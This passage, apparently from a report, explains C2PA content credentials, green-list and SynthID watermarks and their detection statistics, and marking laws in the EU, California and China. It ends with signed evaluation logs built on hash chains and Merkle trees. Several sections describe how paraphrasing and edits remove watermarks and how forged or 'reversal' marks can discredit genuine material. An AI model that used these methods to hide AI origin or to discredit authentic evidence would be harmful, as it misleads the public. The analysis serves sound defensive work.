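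This answer is reasonable for the Nikon case, where the camera signed something it should not have. It works less well for revocation, because a validator that skips the revocation check may still comply with the rules.

Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, and that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Much of version 2.3 was about other things, including new support for live video and plain text. In plain text, software hides the manifest in characters that don't appear on screen.

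Some of its changes give signers more freedom, which leaves viewers with more to check. Software can now put editing actions on the gathered list, so a file's history may contain steps that the signer doesn't vouch for. More types of hash can skip parts of a file. A new kind of assertion can link to a web page without a hash, so the owner could change the page later without affecting the signature.

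### What better engineering cannot repair

C2PA could fix most of the problems described in the April analysis by requiring revocation checks, tying the timestamp to the signed data, extending the hash to the rest of the file and testing validators against a common set of examples. Nikon could fix its double-exposure feature. Together, these changes would stop the pug image from passing validation and prevent anyone from making a Pixel photograph appear to come from another city by editing its metadata.

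The photograph of the monitor would still pass every check, as would a photograph of actors in a staged arrest or a real picture of a different flood with a false caption that its signer vouched for. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance from national cybersecurity agencies that legitimate signers can make misleading assertions. To find out whether the street flooded, a newspaper would have to phone a resident or compare the picture with others from that day.

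The credential can make that work easier. The newspaper can look for other photographs from the same afternoon if it knows when the camera signed the picture and that nobody has edited the picture since. It has less to check if a false picture has no credential.

### When a file has no credential

A missing credential has many possible causes. The photographer may have used an older camera, or a source may have removed the credential to protect their identity. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads also strip credentials. For example, Goedecke notes that sending a picture through Facebook's messages and downloading it again removes the manifest.

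Very few pictures have credentials. According to Goedecke, the image-analysis site FotoForensics receives roughly 900,000 images a year, and about 600 of them, or one in 1,500, have credentials. Nearly all of those are AI-generated. The site's users may not be typical, but Goedecke also notes that the Pixel 10 was the only phone signing photographs by default in July 2026.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more real photographs have credentials. Suppose 900 real photographs and 100 AI fakes are in circulation. If only 9 photographs and 10 fakes have credentials, 981 pictures have none, and 90 of those (9.2%) are fake. That is slightly below the 10% in the whole set, so a missing credential is no reason for suspicion. If instead 855 of the photographs kept their credentials and forgers stripped them from every fake, 145 pictures would have none, and 100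 of those (69%) would be fake.

Goedecke argues that C2PA cannot do much against AI fakes until nearly all cameras sign their pictures and social media companies keep the credentials. Labelling only AI images doesn't stop anyone who wants to deceive, since they can remove the label. C2PA's deployment guidance advises people to treat files with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. That advice is currently too broad for missing credentials, because it would apply to almost every photograph online.

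A missing credential is more suspicious when the sender normally signs its files. If a news agency signs every photograph it distributes and an editor receives an unsigned one in its name, the editor should ask the agency for the original. An invalid credential also deserves a closer look, because it shows that something went wrong after signing. The cause may be a forger, but it may also be an expired certificate or a program that resized the picture.

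## What detecting a watermark shows about an AI output

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, such as in word choices or pixel values, so it can survive copying and some editing, whereas a screenshot loses a picture's content credential because the credential is separate data in the file. Detecting a watermark takes a statistical test, which can flag content that has no watermark or miss a watermark that is there.

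Watermarks became much more common in 2026. EU law has required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code of practice by then. The code accepts watermarks as one way of marking content and commits signatories to providing detectors.

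### How a green list marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a way to hide a pattern in these draws, and researchers still use the method as a baseline for newer schemes.

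Before drawing each token, the software feeds one or more of the preceding tokens and a secret key into a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which might contain half of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token and draws as usual. The lists change at every step, so a word can be green in one sentence and red in the next, and readers don't notice the text favouring particular words.

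A model describing a road after rain might give "wet" and "slippery" a 50% chance each. If only "slippery" is green and δ is 2, its odds rise by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 88%. But if the model is naming the capital of France and gives "Paris" a 99.9% chance, it will still write "Paris" more than 99% of the time even if "Paris" is red. The pattern therefore builds up only where more than one word has a substantial chance.

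### Counting the green tokens

Anyone with the key can test a text without access to the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. For a text of *T* tokens, *g* of them green, where chance alone would make a share *p* green, the score is

*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*Tp*(1 − *p*))

If a green list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.24. On the normal curve, an unmarked text scores at least this high about once in 90,000 times. A detector with its threshold at this score would wrongly flag roughly 110 of ten million unmarked texts.

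| Green tokens out of 200 | *z* | How often an unmarked text scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.41 | 1 in 13 |
| 120 | 2.83 | 1 in 430 |
| 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 140 | 5.66 | 1 in 130 million |

Detection depends on the length of the text as well as the strength of the bias. If 65% of the tokens are green, *z* is 3.0 for a text of 100 tokens and 6.0 for one of 400. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 as an example, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. If the model may use only green tokens, a text of 16 tokens reaches that threshold. But this strict rule would stop the model from writing "Paris" whenever "Paris" was red, so a usable watermark needs a weaker bias and a longer text.

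### What "1 in 90,000" assumes

The formula treats each token in an unmarked text as a separate coin toss with probability *p* of landing green, an assumption that *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) states explicitly. Repeated text violates this assumption, because the same token after the same context always has the same colour. Suppose an unmarked text contains the same 100 tokens twice, and 65 of the 100 are green. The detector counts 130 green tokens out of 200 and gives a score of 4.24, but there were only 100 separate tosses. The correct score is 3.0, which unmarked texts reach about once in 740 times. Ten million texts with this much repetition would therefore produce about 13,500 false flags, instead of the 110 the formula predicts. A detector can largely avoid the problem by counting each repeated phrase once.

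The figure also applies only to a single test with a single key. Checking each text against ten companies' keys gives it ten chances to be flagged, so ten million unmarked texts would produce about 1,100 false flags. Testing several passages from a document and reporting only the highest score also raises the false positive rate.

A smaller error comes from using the normal curve to approximate the true distribution of green tokens. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the approximation is unsuitable because it makes false positives look rarer than they are. In this example, the exact rate for independent tosses is about 1 in 75,000, or 133 false flags in ten million. This error is worth correcting, but it matters far less than the error from repeated text.

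The safest way to find the real rate of false flags is to run the detector on human writing. This takes a lot of text when the rate is low. At a rate of 1 in 90,000, a developer would need about 900,000 unmarked samples to see ten false flags.

### The text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's Claude models use a different method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark changes only the source of the random number used to pick each token and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A green list, by contrast, makes some tokens more likely at each step. Claude's software computes the random number from the key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can later check whether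 they follow its digits.

OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. If a key settles every random choice, the model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. textGrain limits how much of each choice the key can determine and leaves the rest to chance. This keeps the answers varied but leaves less of a pattern to find. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses how well a detector can still perform.

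Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics, which allows less choice of words. Anthropic expects a weaker watermark in factual passages and code for the same reason. A one-letter answer in a multiple-choice test of an AI model would have practically no room for a watermark.

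A 1% false-positive rate is too high for some uses. Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them have OpenAI's watermark. At these rates the detector would flag 80 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If 5,000 of the reviews had the watermark, it would flag 4,000 correctly and 50 wrongly. How likely a flag is to be correct depends on how common watermarked text is, which the website may not know.

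Most people cannot run these tests. Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but a text detector needs a secret key that the company keeps, so outsiders have to trust the company's result. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that in November most people still had no way to test text for Claude's watermark. OpenAI gives access only to researchers and expert organisations that it has approved, citing missed watermarks and false positives. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, warns that attackers can learn from a public detector's results and recommends extra safeguards before a company opens one.

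### SynthID in pictures, video and sound

SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, marks a picture after the generator has finished it. An encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder looks for that change instead of counting tokens, which a picture doesn't have. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can serve any image generator, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Google has to decide how strong a signal counts as a detection and when to treat a result as inconclusive. For sound, SynthID puts the signal into the frequencies.

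Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026. It accepts pictures, video and sound but not text, and it recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to join. By that month, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). The choice of checking tool matters because, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the Gemini app finds only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's website finds only OpenAI's.

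The website gives one of two answers, according to its FAQ, as reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal, which does not rule out AI. For images, the site reports only whether there is a watermark, but for video and audio it also identifies the watermarked segments. Google adds that the detector can, very rarely, detect a watermark in a file that has none. The site has daily limits and bans bulk checking, which should make it harder for attackers to learn from its answers.

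Google has published no accuracy figures for the website. In its own 2025 tests of SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, the decoder found 99.72% of marks after the most damaging alteration tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The next best method found 83.37% of marks. These results are strong but may not carry over to the public detector. Even a 0.1% false positive rate would mean 1,000 false flags for every million unmarked pictures.

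### Editing and paraphrase

Text watermarks are much easier to lose than these image results suggest. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% in a test that changed 25% of the words.

A modest edit can greatly weaken a green-list watermark. Suppose each list depends on the one preceding token, and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A token is still useful to the detector only if both it and the one before it are unchanged, which is true of about 56% of them (0.75 × 0.75). In the text with 130 green tokens, the surplus of 30 shrinks to about 17, and *z* falls from 4.24 to 2.4, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would miss the watermark. About one in 120 unmarked texts would score 2.4 or higher. If each list depended on four preceding tokens, only about 24% of the tokens would still be useful.

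A long, strongly watermarked text can withstand more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens in which an adversary changes 200. If all 1,000 were green and each change turned two of them red, 600 would remain green, and *z* would still be as high as 6.3. Commercial watermarks are weaker than this because their developers also want natural and varied text.

Paraphrasing software changes far more than a quarter of the words. According to Search Engine Journal, a team at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, reported almost complete success against seven recent text watermarks for less than a dollar per million tokens. The team did not test Anthropic's watermark. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but that replacing every word will. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release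 it* (2024) reported that OpenAI had called getting around an earlier, unreleased text detector "trivial". That detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly on text that had been translated or rewritten by another AI model.

Simple changes can also defeat a company's tool for detecting images from its own models. Constantin notes a July 2026 Reuters finding that Meta's tool missed fakes that had only been cropped. Meta's tool is separate from Google's SynthID, so this finding is weak evidence about how well Google's detector works.

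### Forged watermarks

The "1 in 90,000" figure assumes a writer who knows nothing about the key. It doesn't apply to someone who has learned enough about the pattern to imitate it. In an experiment described by Search Engine Journal, researchers paraphrased unwatermarked text so that a detector would find a watermark in it. The detector was supposed to flag only 1 unmarked text in 1,000, but it flagged at least 74% of the good paraphrases. The experiment didn't test Claude's watermark, and Anthropic hasn't said how that watermark differs from the published SynthID-Text, so its resistance to forgery is unknown.

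Forgery could discredit a genuine document. If a whistleblower publishes a memo, somebody could circulate a reworded copy that tests positive for an AI watermark and claim that a chatbot invented the memo. Young and colleagues call these "reversal" attacks, because they make authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. A reversal attack can also use a genuine watermark. A real photograph of a flooded street can gain one when someone makes a trivial edit with an AI tool, and many viewers will take the watermark to mean that AI created the flood.

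A watermark can also end up in another model's output without any intent to deceive. When a developer trains a new model on watermarked text from an older one, the new model may reproduce some of the pattern. A detector might then link a text to a company whose model did not write it.

### What a detection supports

If the detector has a low false-positive rate and there is no sign of forgery, a detection is good evidence that a particular company's model helped to produce the item. In the terms used for records, this is evidence of origin, and it does not show how much the model contributed. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. Google's sample result likewise reads "was made or edited with Google AI". A newspaper that gets this result for a picture of a street still has to find out whether AI generated the whole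 picture or only removed a lamp post.

A watermark test doesn't show who published the item or who asked for it. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify users either.

Detecting a watermark does not show that the content is false. If Claude translates a truthful witness statement, it chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries the watermark even though every fact in it came from the witness. But if Claude only corrects the punctuation of a dishonest statement, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected.

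Robust watermarks are also poor evidence of integrity because they are designed to survive changes. Suppose a medical chatbot's answer has 400 tokens, 260 of them green, and somebody changes the recommended dose from 5 mg to 50 mg by altering one token. If each green list depends only on the preceding token, the edit removes at most two green tokens, and *z* falls only from 6.0 to 5.8. The detector would still correctly attribute the answer to the chatbot, although the chatbot never recommended that dose. A hash of the original answer would expose the change. A "fragile" watermark, which breaks after mild alterations, might also expose it, but could not survive the ordinary editing and compression that an AI label has to withstand.

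### When the detector finds nothing

A detector may find no watermark in an AI output for many innocent reasons. The model may not add watermarks, or the detector may lack the model's key. OpenAI is adding its text watermark by default only for eligible users in the EU, so most ChatGPT text from elsewhere has none. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older Claude models may not mark their text reliably when a developer changes certain word-choice settings. United Nations University notes that the EU code does not cover texts of fewer than 200 tokens. This leaves out most reviews and social media posts.

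A missing watermark doesn't show that a person made the item. It also doesn't show whether the item is true, since people write false reviews and stage photographs without AI.

A negative result is weaker evidence that a text didn't come from a watermarked model if the text has been edited. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 texts, each 200 tokens long, came from ChatGPT with the watermark switched on. If nobody has edited them, the detector clears 1,000 of the ChatGPT texts and 4,950 of the others, so about 17% of the cleared texts are ChatGPT's. If users first changed a quarter of the words and the detector then detects only 17% of the ChatGPT texts, it clears 4,150 of them. ChatGPT's share of the cleared texts is then 46%, barely below the 50% that someone would have guessed without the test.

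## Combining credentials with watermarks, and how people read the result

Content credentials and watermarks fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. But software usually checks them separately, and the results for the same picture can conflict.

### A valid credential on a watermarked AI image

Alexander Nemecek and three colleagues produced this contradiction deliberately in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in the pixels. They then signed one set of copies with an honest manifest, which recorded that Stable Diffusion had created the picture and gave its source type as AI. They signed another set with a misleading manifest, which gave no source type and recorded only that a program called PhotoEditor had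 edited the picture.

The paper says the misleading manifest asserts human authorship, which is a little too strong. The manifest contains no such statement, though many viewers would assume that a person had made the picture. Nemecek and colleagues say the C2PA specification does not require signers to disclose that AI generated a picture. The researchers therefore did not need to steal a key or break a signature. The manifest printed in the paper also does not record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one, which version 2.3 of the specification requires. But an accurate "opened" entry would not have revealed the AI either.

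The researchers submitted three versions of one of the images to the public Content Credentials checking site. The site reported no credential for the version without a manifest, and reported the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated. It displayed the version with the misleading manifest as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that it did not recognise the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. They expect a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning, but did not test this.

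The same thing can happen without intent to deceive. Somebody might open a watermarked AI image in Photoshop, adjust the colours and export it with a credential that lists only the adjustment. The specification does not require the editing program to check for a watermark before signing.

### Checking both at once

Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check that first verifies the manifest and looks for a statement that AI generated the image. It then decodes the watermark and counts it as present if more than 75% of the bits are correct. The table shows the possible results and how many images the researchers tested for each.

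| Valid credential | AI watermark | Result | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence from either | 500 |
| No | Yes | Watermark only | 500 |
| Yes, discloses AI | Yes | The two agree | 500 |
| Yes, does not disclose AI | Yes | Conflict | 2,000 |
| Yes | No | Credential only | 0 |

The 2,000 conflicting images included 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 images into the four states tested.

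This 100% accuracy mainly confirms that Pixel Seal survives these alterations. The decoder recovered at least 90% of the bits from every watermarked image, altered or not. If each bit is like a coin toss, an unmarked image should match about 128 of the 256 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. To pass the threshold, it would have to match more than 192, which is eight standard deviations higher. The result is also less impressive because the researchers knew which watermark to look for, and all 3,500 files came from the same 500 prompts.

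The untested row matters most in practice because genuine signed photographs belong there. A fake would also belong in that row if somebody removed its watermark before signing it. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that such a fake is arguably more dangerous than a conflict, since even the joint check cannot detect it. Without that row, the experiment also did not measure how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine signed photograph.

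A detected conflict is a good reason not to rely on the credential as a full history of the picture, but it doesn't show what went wrong. A forger may have left out the AI source, or an honest user may have exported the picture from a program that didn't prompt them to declare it. Someone may also have copied an AI watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. A conflict also doesn't show that the picture's content is false. An editor who finds one should ask for the original file and ask how the sender made the picture.

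Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require software to check for existing watermarks before signing. That would catch many careless exports, but a program can find only the watermarks it has a detector for.

### Microsoft's test for high confidence

Young and colleagues at Microsoft studied which results are strong enough to show to the public. Besides credentials and watermarks, they considered fingerprints, short values computed from a picture's appearance. Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint usually stays the same after a small edit, so a company can store it in a database and look for matches later. The researchers assumed that a company generates and signs the picture on its own secure servers and can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to look up the stored manifest.

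They list 60 combinations of results from the three checks, allowing for known attacks and errors. Twenty of these give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. In 16 of the 20, the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, and the other two checks make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

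If somebody strips the manifest from a picture but changes nothing else, a checker can use the watermark to find the stored manifest and confirm that the hash matches, so confidence is high. If a social media site has also compressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match. Confidence is then low, because the mismatch could come from harmless compression or from a change to what the picture shows. Recovering manifests through watermarks may therefore help less on social media, where sites often re-encode uploads.

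A fingerprint match without a matching manifest never gives high confidence. Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because people may put too much trust in weaker ones. Forensic investigators, who can compare a weak result with other evidence, would still see every result. This policy would disadvantage honest people without the right equipment. A recording of an atrocity made on an ordinary phone would show no result, and viewers may come to distrust such recordings as credentials become more common. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that tools may later need to show explicitly when they cannot establish provenance.

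The order of the checks is a larger weakness. Once the software finds a valid manifest from a trusted signer, it stops without reading the watermark. The misleading images from Nemecek's experiment would pass this first check if a recognised program had signed them. Microsoft's rule works best when the signer's own servers generated the picture, because the signer then knows how it was made. It works less well for a picture signed on a personal computer, whose owner can alter the signing software. Young and colleagues accept that statements signed there may be inaccurate. Reading the watermark even when the manifest is valid would catch some of these cases.

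High confidence also applies only to provenance. Microsoft could sign an AI picture of a flood that never happened, and the result would correctly be "high". Young and colleagues write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true".

### How an accurate label can discredit a real photograph

One of Microsoft's "reversal" attacks works even though the credential is accurate. Suppose an attacker uses an AI tool to erase a piece of litter from a real photograph of police beating a protester. The tool adds a watermark and signs a credential correctly stating that AI modified part of the picture. A simple checker then reports that the picture is "AI-generated or modified", and people who want to dismiss the beating can point to an official-looking result.

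The joint check from Nemecek's paper would miss the attack. The credential discloses the use of AI and the watermark is consistent with that, so a check that recognised the disclosure would class the photograph as "verified synthetic".

To counter the attack, Young and colleagues would have a checker show a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the area that the AI tool changed, so viewers could see that the edit affected only some litter. This works only if the editing tool records those details and the social media site keeps them. When the researchers posted a Microsoft AI image with a credential on several sites, LinkedIn displayed a credentials icon automatically. Their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show labels that the user had chosen to add.

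### How labels change what people believe

Most people will see at most a short label on a post, and platforms still apply labels inconsistently. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They uploaded content from ten AI tools with standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. They also had experts examine 500 public posts on topics such as elections and public health. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified.

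The missing labels may also affect belief. The literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when researchers put warnings on only some disputed posts, people find the others more credible, even when the researchers explain how they chose which posts to label. Those studies used warnings about credibility, but AI labels may have a similar effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies that question how well AI labels work, including a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues. Between them, these studies found that labels can reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

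The effect of an AI label depends on what people are judging. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which the same literature review describes, participants read Airbnb profiles that people had written. Some participants were told that AI had written them. This lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or with no author given. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment, or on whether participants would recommend the story. They did change beliefs about how the story was made. Participants who saw the human label thought it had taken about 148 minutes to write, a far higher estimate than from those who saw the AI label. The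 study tested only fiction, so it does not show whether an AI label makes a factual claim less believable.

Labels that rate accuracy have a much stronger effect. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) tested headlines with ChatGPT verdicts ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". The reported statistic, F(3, 5062) = 831.62, implies that the verdicts accounted for about a third of the variation in perceived accuracy that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. This effect is large, but the study's design is too different from the fiction experiment's for a direct comparison. The result suggests that a provenance label could do real harm if people mistook it for a verdict on accuracy.

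Labels can also affect how people judge an argument. *Label Over Logic* (2026) gave participants the same texts, some containing logical fallacies, and varied whether the stated source was a person, AI or a combination. It found that the labels biased people's judgements of the fallacies more than language models' judgements.

The newest of these experiments, the face-evaluation study from October 2026, used brain recordings and eye tracking and found that disclosing AI involvement affects how people evaluate faces. According to its literature review, most earlier experiments put different labels on the same human-made item, so they cannot show how people react when a label contradicts what they see. Those experiments therefore offer little guidance on how to present a conflict between a credential and a watermark.

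### What the marking laws require

The main marking laws in the EU, California and China require disclosure of AI involvement, but none requires anyone to check whether the content is true.

| Rule | Who must act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): mark AI output so that software can detect it | Providers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
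| EU AI Act, Article 50(4): visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI text | Those who use AI systems professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| California: hidden marks, optional visible labels and a free detection tool | Providers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| California: show users the provenance data in posts | Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 |
| California: offer provenance data for new recordings | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | 1 January 2028 |

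The later EU date comes from an amendment published in July (Lewis Silkin, 2026), so the marking duty has covered older systems only since this week. The disclosure duty for text applies to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are also exempt, which may leave out much of what appears on social media.

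The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. For pictures, video and sound, it normally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. For plain text, which the code treats as having no place for metadata, it calls for only a watermark.

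Signatories' detectors must report, where technically feasible, whether they found metadata, a watermark or something else. A user could therefore notice that the metadata and the watermark conflict, but the code's rules for providers include no procedure for resolving the conflict. The code defines reliability as how accurately the marks and detectors identify the origin of AI content, so a system could fully meet that standard even if every picture it marked was false.

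The AI Act comes closest to a test of truth in its definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic AI content that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition depends on how the content would appear to a viewer. Under the Commission's guidelines, Mishcon de Reya notes, it is enough that the person or thing shown could plausibly have existed. According to Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines also made clear that no intention to deceive is needed. A company may therefore have to label a realistic AI picture of a flood even if the flood happened as shown, while Article 50 does not require a label on a real photograph of a different flood published with a false caption.

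California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound but not text. The detection tool it requires must show users whether the provider's own system created or altered an item (California Legislature, 2025). Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, said when it took effect, "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe" (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026).

Young and colleagues warn that parts of the California law could make provenance information less trustworthy. From January, platforms must look for provenance data that follows any widely adopted standard. This could include ordinary camera metadata, which anyone can edit, so a platform might display a forged date beside a genuine photograph. The law also requires AI marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, although skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks.

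In 2025, China adopted labelling measures that added to its existing rules on what it calls deep synthesis. According to Young and colleagues, the earlier rules require providers to attach marks to AI-generated or edited content and keep logs. Providers must also add conspicuous labels if the content may confuse or mislead the public, and nobody may delete or hide the labels. The duty to label depends on how the content was made and how people may interpret it, so it does not cover a false report written without AI.

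## Signed evaluation logs and the runs they leave out

Watermarks and content credentials mark what a model produces for its users. To show that a model behaves well, a developer cites test scores, and the evaluation log is the record of how those scores were produced. Engineers already have good ways to make a log hard to alter, but it is much harder to find out about tests that a developer ran and never reported.

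### What a log must contain

A developer that reports a 98% safety score has chosen a model version, a set of prompts, a grader and much else, and different choices could have produced a different score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the language model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark, with different testing software.

Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every task it runs. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the format. The table lists what an outsider needs to reconstruct a score and where Inspect stores each item.

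| Needed to reconstruct the score | Where Inspect keeps it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The evaluation details, with the task and creation time |
| Prompts and expected answers | The samples, one for each test question |
| Tools the model could use | The plan and each sample's record of events |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how random the answers are) | The plan |
| Transcripts | The samples |
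| Grader and its scores | Each sample's scores, with a history of edits |
| Exclusions and failures | The status and error fields; a retry goes into a separate file |
| Aggregation (how single scores become one result) | The results |

A complete Inspect log can still omit information about a run. By default, Inspect keeps raw requests and replies only for errors and the first few calls to a model. The log may also identify the model only by a product name, which can stay the same when the provider changes the underlying model. The reporting checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a bare name, a pinned version, and a hash of the model's weights on the tester's own machine. It also has testers check that each setting takes effect, since a provider's server may accept a setting and then ignore it.

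Anyone with access to an Inspect log can change it. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that records the old score, the editor's name and the reason. But a user can also load the file, alter any part of it and save it without using that function. UK AISI doesn't describe any signing that would expose such a change.

Public reports contain much less than an Inspect log. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats, and on average only 23% of the results in each format gave the temperature. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and test lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The project's website, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives 78% for a larger collection. The exact share is uncertain, but most published scores could not be reconstructed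 even if they were signed.

### Hash chains

Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot on 50 questions. The test software can seal the log as it goes. It hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and so on:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If somebody later changes the score for answer 12 from "dangerous" to "safe", *h*₁₂ changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who received *h*₅₀ at the end of the test can recompute the chain and detect whether anyone has changed, deleted or moved an entry. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a system for financial research that keeps this kind of ledger and records crashes as well as completed trials.

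A long chain is slow to check because an auditor confirming one early entry has to recompute all the later ones. Large public logs use Merkle trees instead. Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, brought this design to internet scale, according to *NovaFabric* (2026). *NovaFabric* applies Merkle trees to records of AI agents' work.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

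Suppose a log keeper has received eight evaluation logs. It hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root of the tree, is left. To prove that the eighth log is in the tree, the keeper gives an auditor an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the seventh log's, the one covering logs five and six, and the one covering logs one to four. The auditor combines them with the eighth log's own hash and checks that the result is the root. In a tree of a million logs, an inclusion proof takes 20 hashes.

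A consistency proof shows that the keeper has added to the tree without changing what was there. If the tree had four logs on Monday and eight on Friday, the keeper supplies the hash covering logs five to eight. The auditor hashes Monday's root together with that hash. If the result is Friday's root, the first four logs are still in place and unchanged.

The keeper could still maintain two trees and show each to different people, which engineers call equivocation. It might show a regulator a tree with ten test runs and show customers a tree with only the last run, and each tree would pass its own checks.

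Outside witnesses can catch a log keeper who presents conflicting trees. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If readers accept a root only when more than half of the witnesses have signed it, the keeper can get two conflicting trees accepted only if at least one witness signs both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

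### Model signing and SCITT

Model signing protects the model's own files. The developer signs a list of the files and stores the signature beside them (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, records each signing in a public append-only log called Rekor (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025, *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*).

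Model signing lets a user check that a downloaded model is the one the developer signed, and an evaluation log can identify a model by its hash. But the hash gives no information about how the developer made the model, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out. The hash also doesn't show that this model gave the answers in the log.

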